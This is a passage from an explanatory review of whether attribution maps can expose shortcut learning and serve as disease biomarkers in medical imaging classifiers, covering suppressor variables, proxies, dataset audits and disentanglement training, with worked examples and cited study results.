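In each successful case, something narrowed the search. Lapuschkin and colleagues could compare the horse classifier with a second model that did not rely on the tag, and anyone could read the tag once a map highlighted it. They did not suspect the aeroplane padding, but it always appeared at the border of the picture, where one would not expect an aeroplane. Tinauer and colleagues suspected skull-stripping from the start and trained networks with and without it. Achara and colleagues chose sex in advance, labelled it and built a balanced network for comparison. Even though Delzer and Bender knew exactly which cue they were looking for, SpRAy failed on four of their nine datasets.

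A hospital that wants to use maps this way would therefore benefit from listing the likely cues first, recording them for every scan, and training a comparison network on data in which they are unrelated to the diagnosis. A shortcut would be much harder to detect if it came from a scanner that slightly altered the contrast of the whole brain and nobody had suspected the scanner.

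## The view that a faithful explanation can misrepresent the biology

Brain-imaging researchers use attribution maps to check models for shortcuts, but also as evidence about disease. They train an accurate classifier, see which regions its maps highlight, and report that the illness affects those regions. Siegel and colleagues, whose benchmark found at least one mapping method accurate on brain scans, argue that such reports can be wrong even when the map is perfectly faithful to the model.

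### Four premises between a map and a biomarker

A map describes a model, and a model reflects the data it learned from. If the data are biased, a correct description of the model can be a false statement about the disease. To read a highlighted region as a biomarker, a measurable sign of disease, a person has to accept four premises:

1. The map correctly shows which parts of the scan the model relies on.
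2. The model relies only on parts that are themselves associated with the diagnosis in its training data.
3. Those associations come from the disease and not from how researchers collected the data.
4. A region associated with the disease is a region that the disease damages.

Premise 3 fails when the dataset is biased. Scanner effects or uneven recruitment create associations that have nothing to do with the disease, the model learns them, and the map shows them correctly. The benchmark does not test for this problem, because Siegel and colleagues removed confounds from it to test premise 1 alone. They say the problem affects "up to 50%" of explanations, but the study they cite measured something else. Their article also discusses proxies, which break premise 4, and suppressor variables, which break premise 2. Both can occur even in a perfectly balanced dataset.

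### Shortcuts and proxies

Suppose that in the earlier two-scanner study, scanner A, which scanned most of the patients, also makes the front of the brain look slightly brighter. A network trained on these scans may treat a bright frontal lobe as a sign of disease. If it does, a faithful map will highlight the frontal lobe because the network relies on it, even though the disease does not affect it. The map cannot show whether the disease affects the frontal lobe, because the software computes the map from only the network and the scan. Repeating the study with more people but the same imbalance would not reveal the error, because it would produce the same map.

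A proxy is a feature that can substitute for another because the two vary together. The ventricles enlarge as the tissue around them shrinks, so a network can estimate the volume of the hippocampus without using the hippocampus itself. This relationship should hold at other hospitals, unlike the link between scanner and diagnosis, and the predictions may be good. But anyone who reads the map as a picture of the damage would be wrong, because the ventricles contain only fluid. A network that relies on them could also misdiagnose a patient whose ventricles are large for another reason, such as some forms of hydrocephalus.

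Proxies are hard to avoid in the brain. In scans from about 46,000 people, Siegel and colleagues found that the brightness of the pallidum, a small structure deep in the brain, correlated with the brightness of voxels almost everywhere. Head size, ageing and the scanner all affect many regions at once. To tie a measurement to a single region, the team had to subtract patterns of variation shared across regions. They chose the number of patterns by eye, subtracting 15 to 55 for volumes and 145 to 425 for the surface area of parts of the cortex.

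A network may even give the proxy more weight. Suppose tissue loss changes the hippocampus and the ventricles by the same amount, in standard units, but the network can measure the ventricles with half the random error. If the errors are independent, the best linear rule weights each measurement by one over its error variance, so the ventricles get four times the weight. A faithful map would show that ratio, which reflects how easy each structure is to measure.

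### A region that only corrects for the scanner

A suppressor variable carries no information about the diagnosis by itself but helps a model cancel noise in another input. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain it with two recording channels, one of which picks up a brain signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, while the other picks up only the disturbance. The same arithmetic applies to two brain regions and a scanner:

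x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Here s is the effect of the disease, 1 in patients and 0 in controls, and d is an offset that the scanner adds to both regions. For now, the offset is unrelated to the diagnosis. A patient with an offset of 2 has readings of 3 and 2. A control with an offset of 3 has readings of 3 and 3. Region 1 looks the same in both people, but subtracting region 2 gives 1 for the patient and 0 for the control. The best linear classifier is therefore

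ŝ = x₁ − x₂

with weights of 1 and −1. Region 2 gets as much weight as region 1, although its readings contain no information about who is ill.

A suppressor can even get a larger weight than the informative channel. In another example by Haufe and colleagues, one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label and the other only 0.04. The best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label.

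Most attribution methods reproduce these weights in the map. The gradient of x₁ − x₂ is 1 for region 1 and −1 for region 2 at every point, so SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, gives the same result. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for many popular methods on a two-input problem of this type and found that most gave the suppressor a non-zero score.

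Such a map is faithful, since the classifier would fail without region 2. As *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) points out, the map would therefore pass a test that erases highlighted regions and looks for a drop in accuracy. Yet the classifier's output does not depend on the scanner's offset. If the offset rises by 5, both readings rise by 5 and the output stays the same. So when a map highlights a region that carries scanner information, the model may be exploiting the scanner, which is a serious fault, or correcting for it, which is desirable.

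Head size could produce the same ambiguity in a dementia classifier. A small hippocampus is weaker evidence of dementia in a small head, so a good classifier might measure the skull to adjust for it, even if skull size has no association with dementia. Its map would then highlight the edge of the head, just as it would if the classifier were using a shortcut there. How often this happens is unknown. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) shows with simulated data that many methods fail to reject suppressors, but it also describes the effect of suppressors in practice as hard to estimate.

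### Activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues propose converting the weights of a linear model into an activation pattern. The weights describe how to combine the regions to recover the disease signal. The pattern describes how strongly each region varies with the recovered signal. For a classifier with one output, it is the covariance of each input with the output, divided by the variance of the output:

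aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

In the two-region example, ŝ equals s, so

Cov(x₁, ŝ) = Cov(s + d, s) = Var(s) + Cov(d, s) = Var(s)

Cov(x₂, ŝ) = Cov(d, s) = 0

Dividing by Var(s) gives a pattern of 1 for region 1 and 0 for region 2. The conversion would also remove the four-to-one weighting toward the ventricles in the earlier example, because tissue loss changes both structures equally.

The team tested the method on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, in which a distracting signal was much stronger than the signal of interest. The weights had a correlation of 0.44 to 0.76 with the true location of the signal of interest, depending on the classifier, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for the patterns. The weights also highlighted a corner that contained only the distractor, consistently enough to pass a significance test, which shows that a stable result can still be wrong. Computing the covariance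 of each channel with the true label worked as well as the patterns, so a researcher who only wants to locate the signal may not need a classifier.

The zero for region 2 depends on the assumption that offset and diagnosis are unrelated. Suppose instead that scanner A adds an offset of 1, scanner B adds none, and scanner A again has 400 of the 500 patients and 100 of the 500 controls. The covariance of offset and diagnosis is then 0.15, the variance of the diagnosis is 0.25, and the pattern becomes 1.6 for region 1 and 0.6 for region 2. The classifier is still x₁ − x₂, which is right about everyone and unaffected by the scanner. Region 2 now gets a nonzero score because its readings are associated with the diagnosis in this dataset. Activation patterns therefore deal with suppressors but not with biased recruitment. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, which is that data analysis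 cannot distinguish correlations that arise naturally in the brain from those created by a study's design.

A classifier's weights can also hide a shortcut. Suppose recruitment is still unbalanced, but region 1 now has random measurement error with a standard deviation of about half the disease effect. A negative weight on region 2 would help correct region 1 for the scanner offset, while a positive weight would help because a high offset suggests a patient. These effects cancel exactly at an error variance of 0.27, where the best least-squares rule is 0.375 × x₁ plus a constant. A faithful map would show only region 1, which the disease does affect. Yet moving the same person from scanner B to scanner A would raise the output by 0.375, because region 1 still contains the offset. The activation pattern would at least give grounds for suspicion, with scores of 2.7 for region 1 and 1.0 for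 region 2.

Whether region 2 should score zero depends on the map's purpose. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) contrasts a loan applicant, who wants to know what would change a model's decision, with a biologist, who wants to know which genes matter. It finds that each purpose calls for a different version of the same attribution method. Someone checking a classifier before using it at a new hospital is in the applicant's position. If the scanner there shifts region 2 but not region 1, the subtraction will introduce errors, and a pattern that gives region 2 a zero hides that risk.

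### Extending the correction to neural networks

A neural network has no single set of weights to convert, so *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) makes the conversion separately for each image. Its method, PatternLocal, first fits a simple linear model that imitates the network near the image. It then applies this linear model to the training images, giving more weight to those that resemble the image, and computes how each input varies with the linear model's output to produce a local activation pattern.

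They illustrate it with three inputs:

x₁ = s₁ + d,  x₂ = s₂ − d,  x₃ = d

The label depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, so x₃ is useful only for removing d from x₁ and x₂. The ideal score is (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). When s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1, its gradient with respect to x₁, x₂ and x₃ is −1, 2 and 3, so the suppressor, x₃, gets the largest value. PatternLocal gives the three variables scores in the proportions −1, 2 and 0.

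That derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, so it holds only if the neighbourhood around the image is wide enough to preserve them. In a very narrow, round neighbourhood, the inputs vary almost independently, and the result returns to the gradient, which includes the suppressor. But if the neighbourhood is too wide, the explanation is no longer specific to the image. The user has to find a compromise. Gjølbye and colleagues did this by tuning the settings on images for which they knew the correct answer, but a hospital would not have such images.

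On synthetic images of block shapes against noise, PatternLocal generally assigned less importance to areas outside the shapes than other attribution methods did. When the shapes could move and rotate and the background noise was correlated, it still beat those methods but did no better than simple edge detectors, which do not examine the network. The team also tested it on 7,500 brain MRI slices with artificial lesions. In the article's examples, its maps matched the lesions better than those of LIME, a common method that also fits a local linear model, while the edge detectors failed because the lesions had no clear edges. PatternLocal needs aligned training images similar to the one it explains. Alignment is routine for brain scans, but privacy rules may prevent a hospital from obtaining the training data. Gjølbye and colleagues call attribution maps suggestive, not definitive.

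Another approach is to remove the correlations before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) tested five techniques for decorrelating the inputs, with 16 attribution methods. The three best techniques brought average accuracy close to the level for images with uncorrelated backgrounds, but the benefit varied between attribution methods and networks. The images had only 64 pixels. Most of the techniques need the covariance of every pair of inputs, which means about half a trillion values for a scan with a million voxels.

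### The prediction-explanation fallacy

Even without biased data or suppressors, one accurate model is a poor guide to what a disease does. *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* (Del Giudice, 2024) is named for the mistake of treating a model built for prediction as an explanation, without considering how the two goals conflict. Many prediction methods shrink weights or set most of them to zero because this improves accuracy on new people. The resulting model may use five brain regions when fifty differ slightly between patients and controls.

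Models that rely on different features can also be equally accurate, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Suppose a disease shrinks the left and right hippocampus equally, and their volumes are almost perfectly correlated. Classifiers that use the left one, the right one or the average of both will be about equally accurate. Faithful maps of the three will highlight different tissue, so a map that highlights only one side isn't evidence that the disease spares the other.

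Some of Del Giudice's examples come from research on sex differences in the brain. In a 2019 study, Luo and colleagues identified people's sex from the shape of the cortex with 97% accuracy, then used the classifier's weights to conclude that the main differences lay in the frontal and limbic lobes. Their method assumed that only a few features matter, so it would have produced a map with few regions even if the differences were widespread. Del Giudice says only that the weights are weak support for the conclusion, not that it is false.

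Disagreement between models about which regions matter can also mislead. In 2021, Sanchis-Segura and colleagues trained five classifiers on the same grey-matter volumes. All were 86% to 90% accurate, and their scores for individual people correlated at 0.87 on average, but they appeared to rely on different regions. The researchers took this as evidence against distinct male and female types of brain. Del Giudice replies that such disagreement is expected even when the underlying differences are stable, so it is not evidence either way.

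Del Giudice accepts that a predictive model can explain a phenomenon if its assumptions fit, for example if a disease really does affect only a few regions. He also recommends comparing the model with a standard statistical analysis. In a 2018 study by Sepehrband and colleagues, several regions contributed to a classifier's predictions but showed no significant sex difference on their own. Del Giudice suggests that the classifier may have detected complex interactions there. But suppressors would produce the same result, so further tests are needed before anyone concludes that these regions differ between the sexes.

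### When a map of a shortcut is a success

Defenders of attribution maps can reply that a map that highlights a shortcut is working as intended. If a network relies on the scanner, its developers need to know, and a map that highlighted the hippocampus instead would be worse. Siegel and colleagues partly agree, and attribute the problem to machine learning in general, not to the explanation methods. The defenders are right about faithfulness, but developers benefit only if they recognise the shortcut, and they may not be able to do so from the map alone.

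According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, the missing information is how the data arose, including which variables cause which. If a region might carry scanner information, researchers could narrow the possibilities by checking whether it is associated with the diagnosis in a sample where scanner and disease are unrelated, and by scanning the same person on two machines to see whether the prediction changes.

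| Why the model relies on the region | Associated with the diagnosis in a balanced sample? | Same person on another scanner |
|---|---|---|
| It exploits the scanner | No | Prediction changes |
| It uses an anatomical proxy | Yes | Little change |
| It corrects for the scanner | No | Little change, if the scanner affects both regions equally |

A region that the disease damages and a region that is only a proxy would give the same results. Telling them apart takes knowledge of the disease, or patients in whom the two regions do not change together.

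Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested in *Feature salience* whether the maps differ between a harmful cue and a harmless one. They made three training sets from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, adding a translucent watermark to 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first set, to half of each in the second, and to none in the third. The table gives the AUC of networks trained on each set.

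| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Only the networks in the first row had learned the watermark as a shortcut, but all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three kinds of network. The watermark's presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the maps gave that area, while whether it had been linked to the label in training explained at most 3%. A developer could not have told from one of these maps whether the network had learned the shortcut.

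Some of the importance given to the watermark may have been accurate, since networks trained without watermarks did somewhat worse when one appeared. Clark and colleagues also discarded the sign of each score, though the sign might have helped separate evidence for "dog" from a correction. They used photographs rather than brain scans, and did not test SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. In the horse study by Lapuschkin and colleagues, the maps highlighted the source tag for only one of the two models. But those researchers edited the pictures to confirm that the model used the tag, rather than relying on the maps alone.

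## The view that attribution maps miss unknown shortcuts

An attribution map exposes a shortcut only if a person recognises it there, and sceptics argue that people rarely do unless they already know what to look for. A map can show a hospital's text tag only if the image contains the tag, and a cue such as graininess has no outline to recognise. Maps may also mislead people by highlighting features that the model hardly uses. Most of the evidence comes from X-rays and photographs, where researchers can plant a cue and know where it is.

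### Planted signals that the user does not know about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe an engineer who has to check a trained network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She does not know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the images. The team tested whether explanations would reveal such a signal to someone in her position.

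They trained networks on hand X-rays, which show how far a child's skeleton has developed, on knee X-rays, and on photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset they added a signal to the training images of only one class. The signal was a text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, it marked children who had not reached puberty. The tag and the stripes are easy to see, but the blur is not.

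Before looking at any maps, the team checked which networks used the signal. They added the signal to images that lacked it and that a network had assigned to other classes, then counted how often the network's answer changed to the marked class. They treated a network as relying on the signal if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

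They then compared maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. The ideal map in the table gives importance only to the signal. Guided Backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. The table's figures are for hand X-rays.

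| Comparison | Signal | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network and ideal map, signal in the image | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Sound network and ideal map, signal in the image | Tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut network and sound network, no signal in the image | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
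| | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The maps showed the tag fairly well when the image contained it. They did not show the blur, even though the networks relied on it as heavily as on the tag, so knowing about the blur in advance would hardly have helped.

A highlighted tag was also weak evidence that the network used it, because the maps gave the tag considerable importance even for sound networks. In the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map slightly better for sound networks (0.76) than for shortcut networks (0.71).

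The last two rows represent the situation of an engineer whose test images happen not to contain the signal. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her. By their own scale, three of the four methods gave clearly different maps for the two networks, but she has only one network and cannot make that comparison. Even if she could, a difference would not be clear evidence of a shortcut, because two sound networks trained from different random starting points may also produce different maps.

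The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The team told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound network, not told | Sound network, told | Shortcut network, not told | Shortcut network, told |
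|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

People who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the shortcut network one point lower than the sound one, so the maps were of some use. But they still gave the shortcut network a 3, which is not a rejection. Only people who knew about the signals and saw concept scores rejected it.

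TCAV is a method that produces concept scores. The user collects images that share a feature, such as a tag, and the software finds the corresponding direction in the network's internal features. It then measures whether moving in that direction raises the score for a class. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them, and gave fewer false alarms than the maps, but it performed poorly on the blur. Scores for ordinary anatomical features, such as the wrist, did not reveal that the network relied on a tag, so the user still has to think of the right feature to test.

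### Known confounds in chest X-rays

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) asked the narrower question of whether a map highlights a cue whose location the researchers already know. They trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, adding one of three artefacts to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the images with the condition and to none of the images of healthy hearts. The artefacts were a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, and a slanted strip that hid the bottom of the image. The test images contained the artefact in the same proportion, so the networks' AUC rose with the contamination and almost reached 1 at 100%.

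The team scored each explanation method only on images in which adding the artefact changed the diagnosis. They measured how much of the artefact lay among the 10% of pixels ranked most important. They also checked whether the map changed when the artefact did, because a map that stays the same when the diagnosis changes cannot explain the change.

SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP hides patches of the image in many combinations and calculates each patch's average effect on the score. It worked very well on tags but poorly on the bright lines. Sun and colleagues think this is because a small tag fits inside one patch. Attri-Net is a classifier with a built-in explanation: it generates a map for each disease, then makes the diagnosis from those maps. It was the only method that showed the bright lines in a form people could interpret. Gradient-based methods did poorly. Guided Backpropagation,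 for example, gave the artefact about the same importance whether or not the training data had linked it to the disease.

Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify a model's dependence on a spurious cue. This is evidence against the claim that no explanation method can do so, but only for cues with a definite position. The study also did not include users. Its software was set up with the pixels to check and the images to leave out, information a radiologist would not have when looking at an unfamiliar network.

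### Why bright and sharp features attract importance

False alarms occur partly because some attribution methods respond to how conspicuous a feature is. In the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, maps highlighted the watermark whether or not the network had learned it as a shortcut. The researchers considered several reasons the maps might highlight it: the watermark predicts the label, the network uses it as a suppressor to clean up the pixels around it, it is new to the network, or it simply stands out.

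The average importance of pixels in the watermarked area, relative to the average for the whole image, was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, for every kind of network. The highest values came from networks trained without watermarks, although the shortcut networks should have had the highest values if the maps mainly reflected what a network had learned. The watermark's novelty therefore had some effect, but it cannot explain why the other networks also highlighted the watermark. A simple edge detector, which does not use a network at all, produced similar maps.

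To separate the effects of brightness and edges, the team reversed the pixel values, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright ones had low numbers. The images still contained the same information, and networks trained on them were about as accurate as before. Gradient SHAP and one version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. Integrated Gradients did the same for two of the three kinds of network. Deconvolution (a relative of Guided Backpropagation) and a second version of LRP still highlighted the watermark, which suggests that they respond more to its edges than to its brightness.

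The way pixel values are stored can affect Integrated Gradients scores because the method multiplies the average gradient by the difference between a pixel's value and the baseline. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the average gradient stays the same. A watermark that raises a pixel's value from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles the pixel's score. If the brightness scale is reversed, the same watermark lowers the value from 0.6 to 0.2 and cuts the score to a third. Either change can happen even if the network's reliance on the watermark stays the same.

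Clark and colleagues used one type of network and the default settings of each method, so other combinations may do better. They also did not measure how much importance the methods assigned to the cats and dogs. Their results are still a reason to be careful with T1-weighted scans, in which white matter is bright and the ventricles have sharp edges in everyone.

### Cues that cover the whole brain

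A tag or watermark occupies one part of an image, but a scanner's contrast or noise affects every voxel. The closest test of such a cue is a second experiment by Clark and colleagues. They took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, then darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these pictures relied heavily on lightness, with an AUC of 0.97 on similar images but only 0.64 when lightness was unrelated to the label.

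The team converted each photograph into separate channels for hue, lightness and saturation and measured what share of the importance each method assigned to lightness. For four of the five methods, that share depended on the test image's brightness and hardly at all on whether the network had learned lightness as a shortcut. A person checking a brain-scan classifier could not make this measurement, because a scan has only one channel, so importance from overall brightness is assigned to the same voxels as importance from anatomy.

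Diffuse cues are also hard to see because a map divides their contribution among many voxels. In the earlier example of a patient with a shrunken hippocampus on scanner A, the scanner contributed 1.39 to the log odds and the hippocampus 1.10. Suppose the scanner changes contrast evenly across a brain of 1.2 million voxels, and the left and right hippocampus together occupy 7,000. Each voxel then gets about 0.0000012 for the scanner, and each voxel in the hippocampus gets another 0.00016 for the shrinkage. On a faithful map, the hippocampus would be more than 130 times as bright as the rest of the brain, even though the scanner contributes more in total and determines every diagnosis.

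A scanner cue may also gather on anatomy that the disease affects. Suppose a network recognises a scanner by how sharp or grainy its images are, and measures this by adding up the squared differences between neighbouring voxels:

S = Σ (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)²

The plain gradient at voxel i is then

|∂S/∂xᵢ| = 2 |2xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ₊₁|

Inside white matter, where neighbours differ by at most 0.02, this is no more than 0.08. At the edge of a ventricle, where brightness drops from 0.8 to 0.2, it is about 1.2, at least 15 times as large. This scanner detector's map would therefore trace the ventricles and cortical folds. Real networks are more complicated, but one of Souza and colleagues' site classifiers produced similar maps.

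### What comparing maps can recover

Defenders of maps can reply that readers can compare maps from two networks instead of interpreting one map alone. If both sets of maps are made from the same scans, any effect of brightness or edges that comes from the scans alone appears in both, and the remaining difference must come from the networks. OSCAR uses this idea when it compares a suspect classifier with a baseline.

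Clark and colleagues' own data partly support the reply. All five methods gave the watermarked area slightly more importance in shortcut networks than in networks trained with the watermark on half of each class. The differences were statistically significant but small. The largest explained 3% of the variation, which corresponds to about a third of a standard deviation. Even with a difference that large, if one map were drawn at random from each kind of network, the shortcut network's map would give the watermark more importance only about 60% of the time. Averaging over hundreds of images would make the difference much easier to detect. In the lightness experiment, Deconvolution gave lightness slightly more importance for both darkened and brightened pictures, but only in networks that had learned the shortcut, so comparing networks can sometimes reveal a diffuse cue as well.

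In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo and Islas Montero reply directly to Adebayo and colleagues, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting spurious correlations the user does not know about.

However, the comparison depends on having a second network that does not rely on the scanner. Training one requires data in which scanner and diagnosis are unrelated, and researchers would only collect such data if they already suspected the scanner. Clark and colleagues also trained 25 networks of each kind. With only one of each, ordinary variation between training runs could hide a small difference or create one.

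Comparing groups of patients under a single network requires no second network but brings back the problem of salience. If scanner A produces brighter scans than scanner B, the average attribution maps for the two scanners may differ even when the network's predictions don't depend on the scanner.

### Auditing the dataset for possible shortcuts

Sceptics prefer to start with the data. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026) gives an example from dermatology. One clinic specialises in cancer and often includes a ruler in its photographs to track a tumour's growth, while another sees general patients and uses a different camera. A network trained on both sets can easily learn that rulers and camera quality indicate cancer. The article covers G-AUDIT, a tool that Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues developed at Johns Hopkins University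 and the US Food and Drug Administration and described in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025).

G-AUDIT gives every recorded attribute of a dataset, such as age, sex or year of collection, two scores. *Utility* measures how much the attribute reveals about the label. It is based on mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about the label Y once someone knows the attribute A:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

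Here H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a label equally likely to be "patient" or "control". In the two-scanner study with 400 and 100 patients, the mutual information with the diagnosis is 0.28 bits for the scanner and 0.19 bits for the hippocampus. In the version with 350 and 150, the scanner's mutual information falls to 0.12 bits.

*Detectability* measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. But since most people on scanner A are patients, a network could guess the scanner partly from a shrunken hippocampus, which would make the scanner seem more visible than it is. When the disease causes the changes in the image, as it does here, G-AUDIT trains separate networks for patients and controls, so that signs of the disease can't help identify the scanner.

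An attribute that scores high on both is a possible shortcut. Drenkow and colleagues audited a collection of 25,331 skin lesion images labeled malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
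| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The team had resized all images to the same dimensions, yet a network could still predict their original size. Original size and year probably indicate which camera or clinic an image came from. An audit of age, sex and skin colour alone would have missed the three riskiest attributes.

A utility as small as 0.05 bits corresponds, for two equal groups, to a scanner that imaged 63% of patients and 37% of controls. To estimate the possible loss in performance, the team planted a perfectly detectable artificial mark, linked it to the label with varying strength, and tested the networks on images in which the link was reversed. At the utilities in the table, AUC fell by up to about 0.2. This is a worst case, because the association is unlikely to reverse completely at a real hospital.

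The audit works before anyone trains a diagnostic network. It can also detect diffuse cues, because the network that predicts the attribute can use the whole image. An earlier version, *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably identified artefacts that people could barely see. Drenkow and colleagues did not apply G-AUDIT to brain scans, but the Parkinson's collection that Souza and colleagues used has both warning signs, since a network could recognise most sites and the proportion of patients varied sharply between them.

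But an audit identifies only possible shortcuts. It would flag the scanner in the 350-and-150 study, even though the scanner never determines the best classifier's diagnosis. It would also flag a shrunken hippocampus if it were recorded, and only someone who knows the disease can tell that the shrinkage is a sign of illness and the scanner is not. An audit is also limited to recorded attributes. Scan files usually record the scanner model and settings, but a coil fault or a change in how technicians position the head may go unrecorded.

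### Editing the suspected cue

Once an audit has identified a suspected cue, researchers can edit it and see whether the prediction changes. Adebayo and colleagues ran such a test before making any maps, and it separated networks that used the blur from those that did not, which the maps could not do. With a brain scan, researchers could similarly add noise, smooth the image or change its contrast so that it looks like a scan from the other machine, without changing the anatomy.

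Such a test should record the score as well as the diagnosis. In the 350-and-150 study, switching scanners would not change anyone's diagnosis, but it would lower the probability of disease for a person with a shrunken hippocampus from 88% on scanner A to 56% on scanner B.

Converting one scanner's images into another's is harder than editing a tag. Software that learns the conversion from patients on scanner A and controls on scanner B may also learn to remove atrophy, and the prediction would then change because a real sign of disease was removed. An unrealistic edit can also change the prediction of a network that does not use the cue, just as erasing parts of an image can.

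Generative models may help when nobody knows which shortcut to look for. They can produce a counterfactual, an altered version of an image that shows what it might look like with a different diagnosis. If a generated X-ray "with pneumonia" also contains a new catheter, the catheter is a possible shortcut to investigate. *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) uses synthetic chest X-rays to look for such confounders, and three radiologists labelled confounders in the real images to check the results. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, use counterfactuals to find and remove shortcuts that arise when one class is rare.

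A catheter is easy to spot, but a slight change in contrast across the whole brain might be as hard to notice in a counterfactual image as in a heatmap. Software could still measure the change by subtracting the original image from the counterfactual.

### Training a model to keep cue and disease apart

If the cue is known and recorded, researchers can also try to stop the network from using it. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared several ways of doing so on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and retinal scans. None of the datasets contained brain MRI, but the cue in the retinal scans resembles a scanner effect. To simulate acquisition noise, Müller and Berens used a filter that removes a narrow band of fine detail from the whole image, and they linked this filter to drusen, small deposits under the retina. In the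 chest X-rays, the label was fluid around the lungs and the cue was the patient's sex.

In each training set, 95% of the images followed the link between cue and label. The simplest remedy was rebalancing, which repeats images from the rare combinations until the link disappears. Most of the others were forms of disentanglement. The network divides its internal features into two parts, z₁ and z₂, predicts the disease from z₁ and the cue from z₂, and pays a penalty if the two parts are related:

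total loss = ½ (disease error + cue error) + λ D(z₁, z₂)

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, and the methods differ in how they calculate D. Distance correlation measures whether images that are close in z₁ also tend to be close in z₂. A mutual information estimator trains a second network to distinguish real pairs of z₁ and z₂ from shuffled ones. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the distributions of z₁ and z₂. Adversarial training uses a single set of features and penalises the network when a second classifier can predict the cue from them.

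The table gives the AUC for disease on test images where the link between cue and disease is reversed, because these images show reliance on the cue most clearly. The "cue readable" columns show how often a simple classifier correctly identified the cue from the features meant for the disease (chance is 50%).

| Method | Chest X-rays, AUC | Sex readable | Retinal scans, AUC | Filter readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
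| No correction | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 | 80% |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 69% | 0.93 | 76% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 | 77% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 | 55% |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 | 53% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy and rebalancing | 0.77 | 60% | 0.93 | 96% |

Without correction, the chest X-ray network had an AUC of 0.79 on the original test images but did slightly worse than chance when the link was reversed. Combining distance correlation with rebalancing gave the most consistent results across the three datasets. On the retinal scans, it nearly restored the AUC of 0.99 that networks achieved on images without the filter. A diffuse cue is therefore not especially hard to remove if every training image has a label for it.

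The last row shows another cue that a network encodes but may not use. The filter could be identified from the disease features 96% of the time, yet the network classified most reversed images well. The high figure probably results from a weakness in the penalty, which can be close to zero even when z₁ and z₂ are completely dependent. If they were exact copies, for example, their distributions would be identical. Brown and colleagues' shortcut testing could help check whether the network uses the filter.

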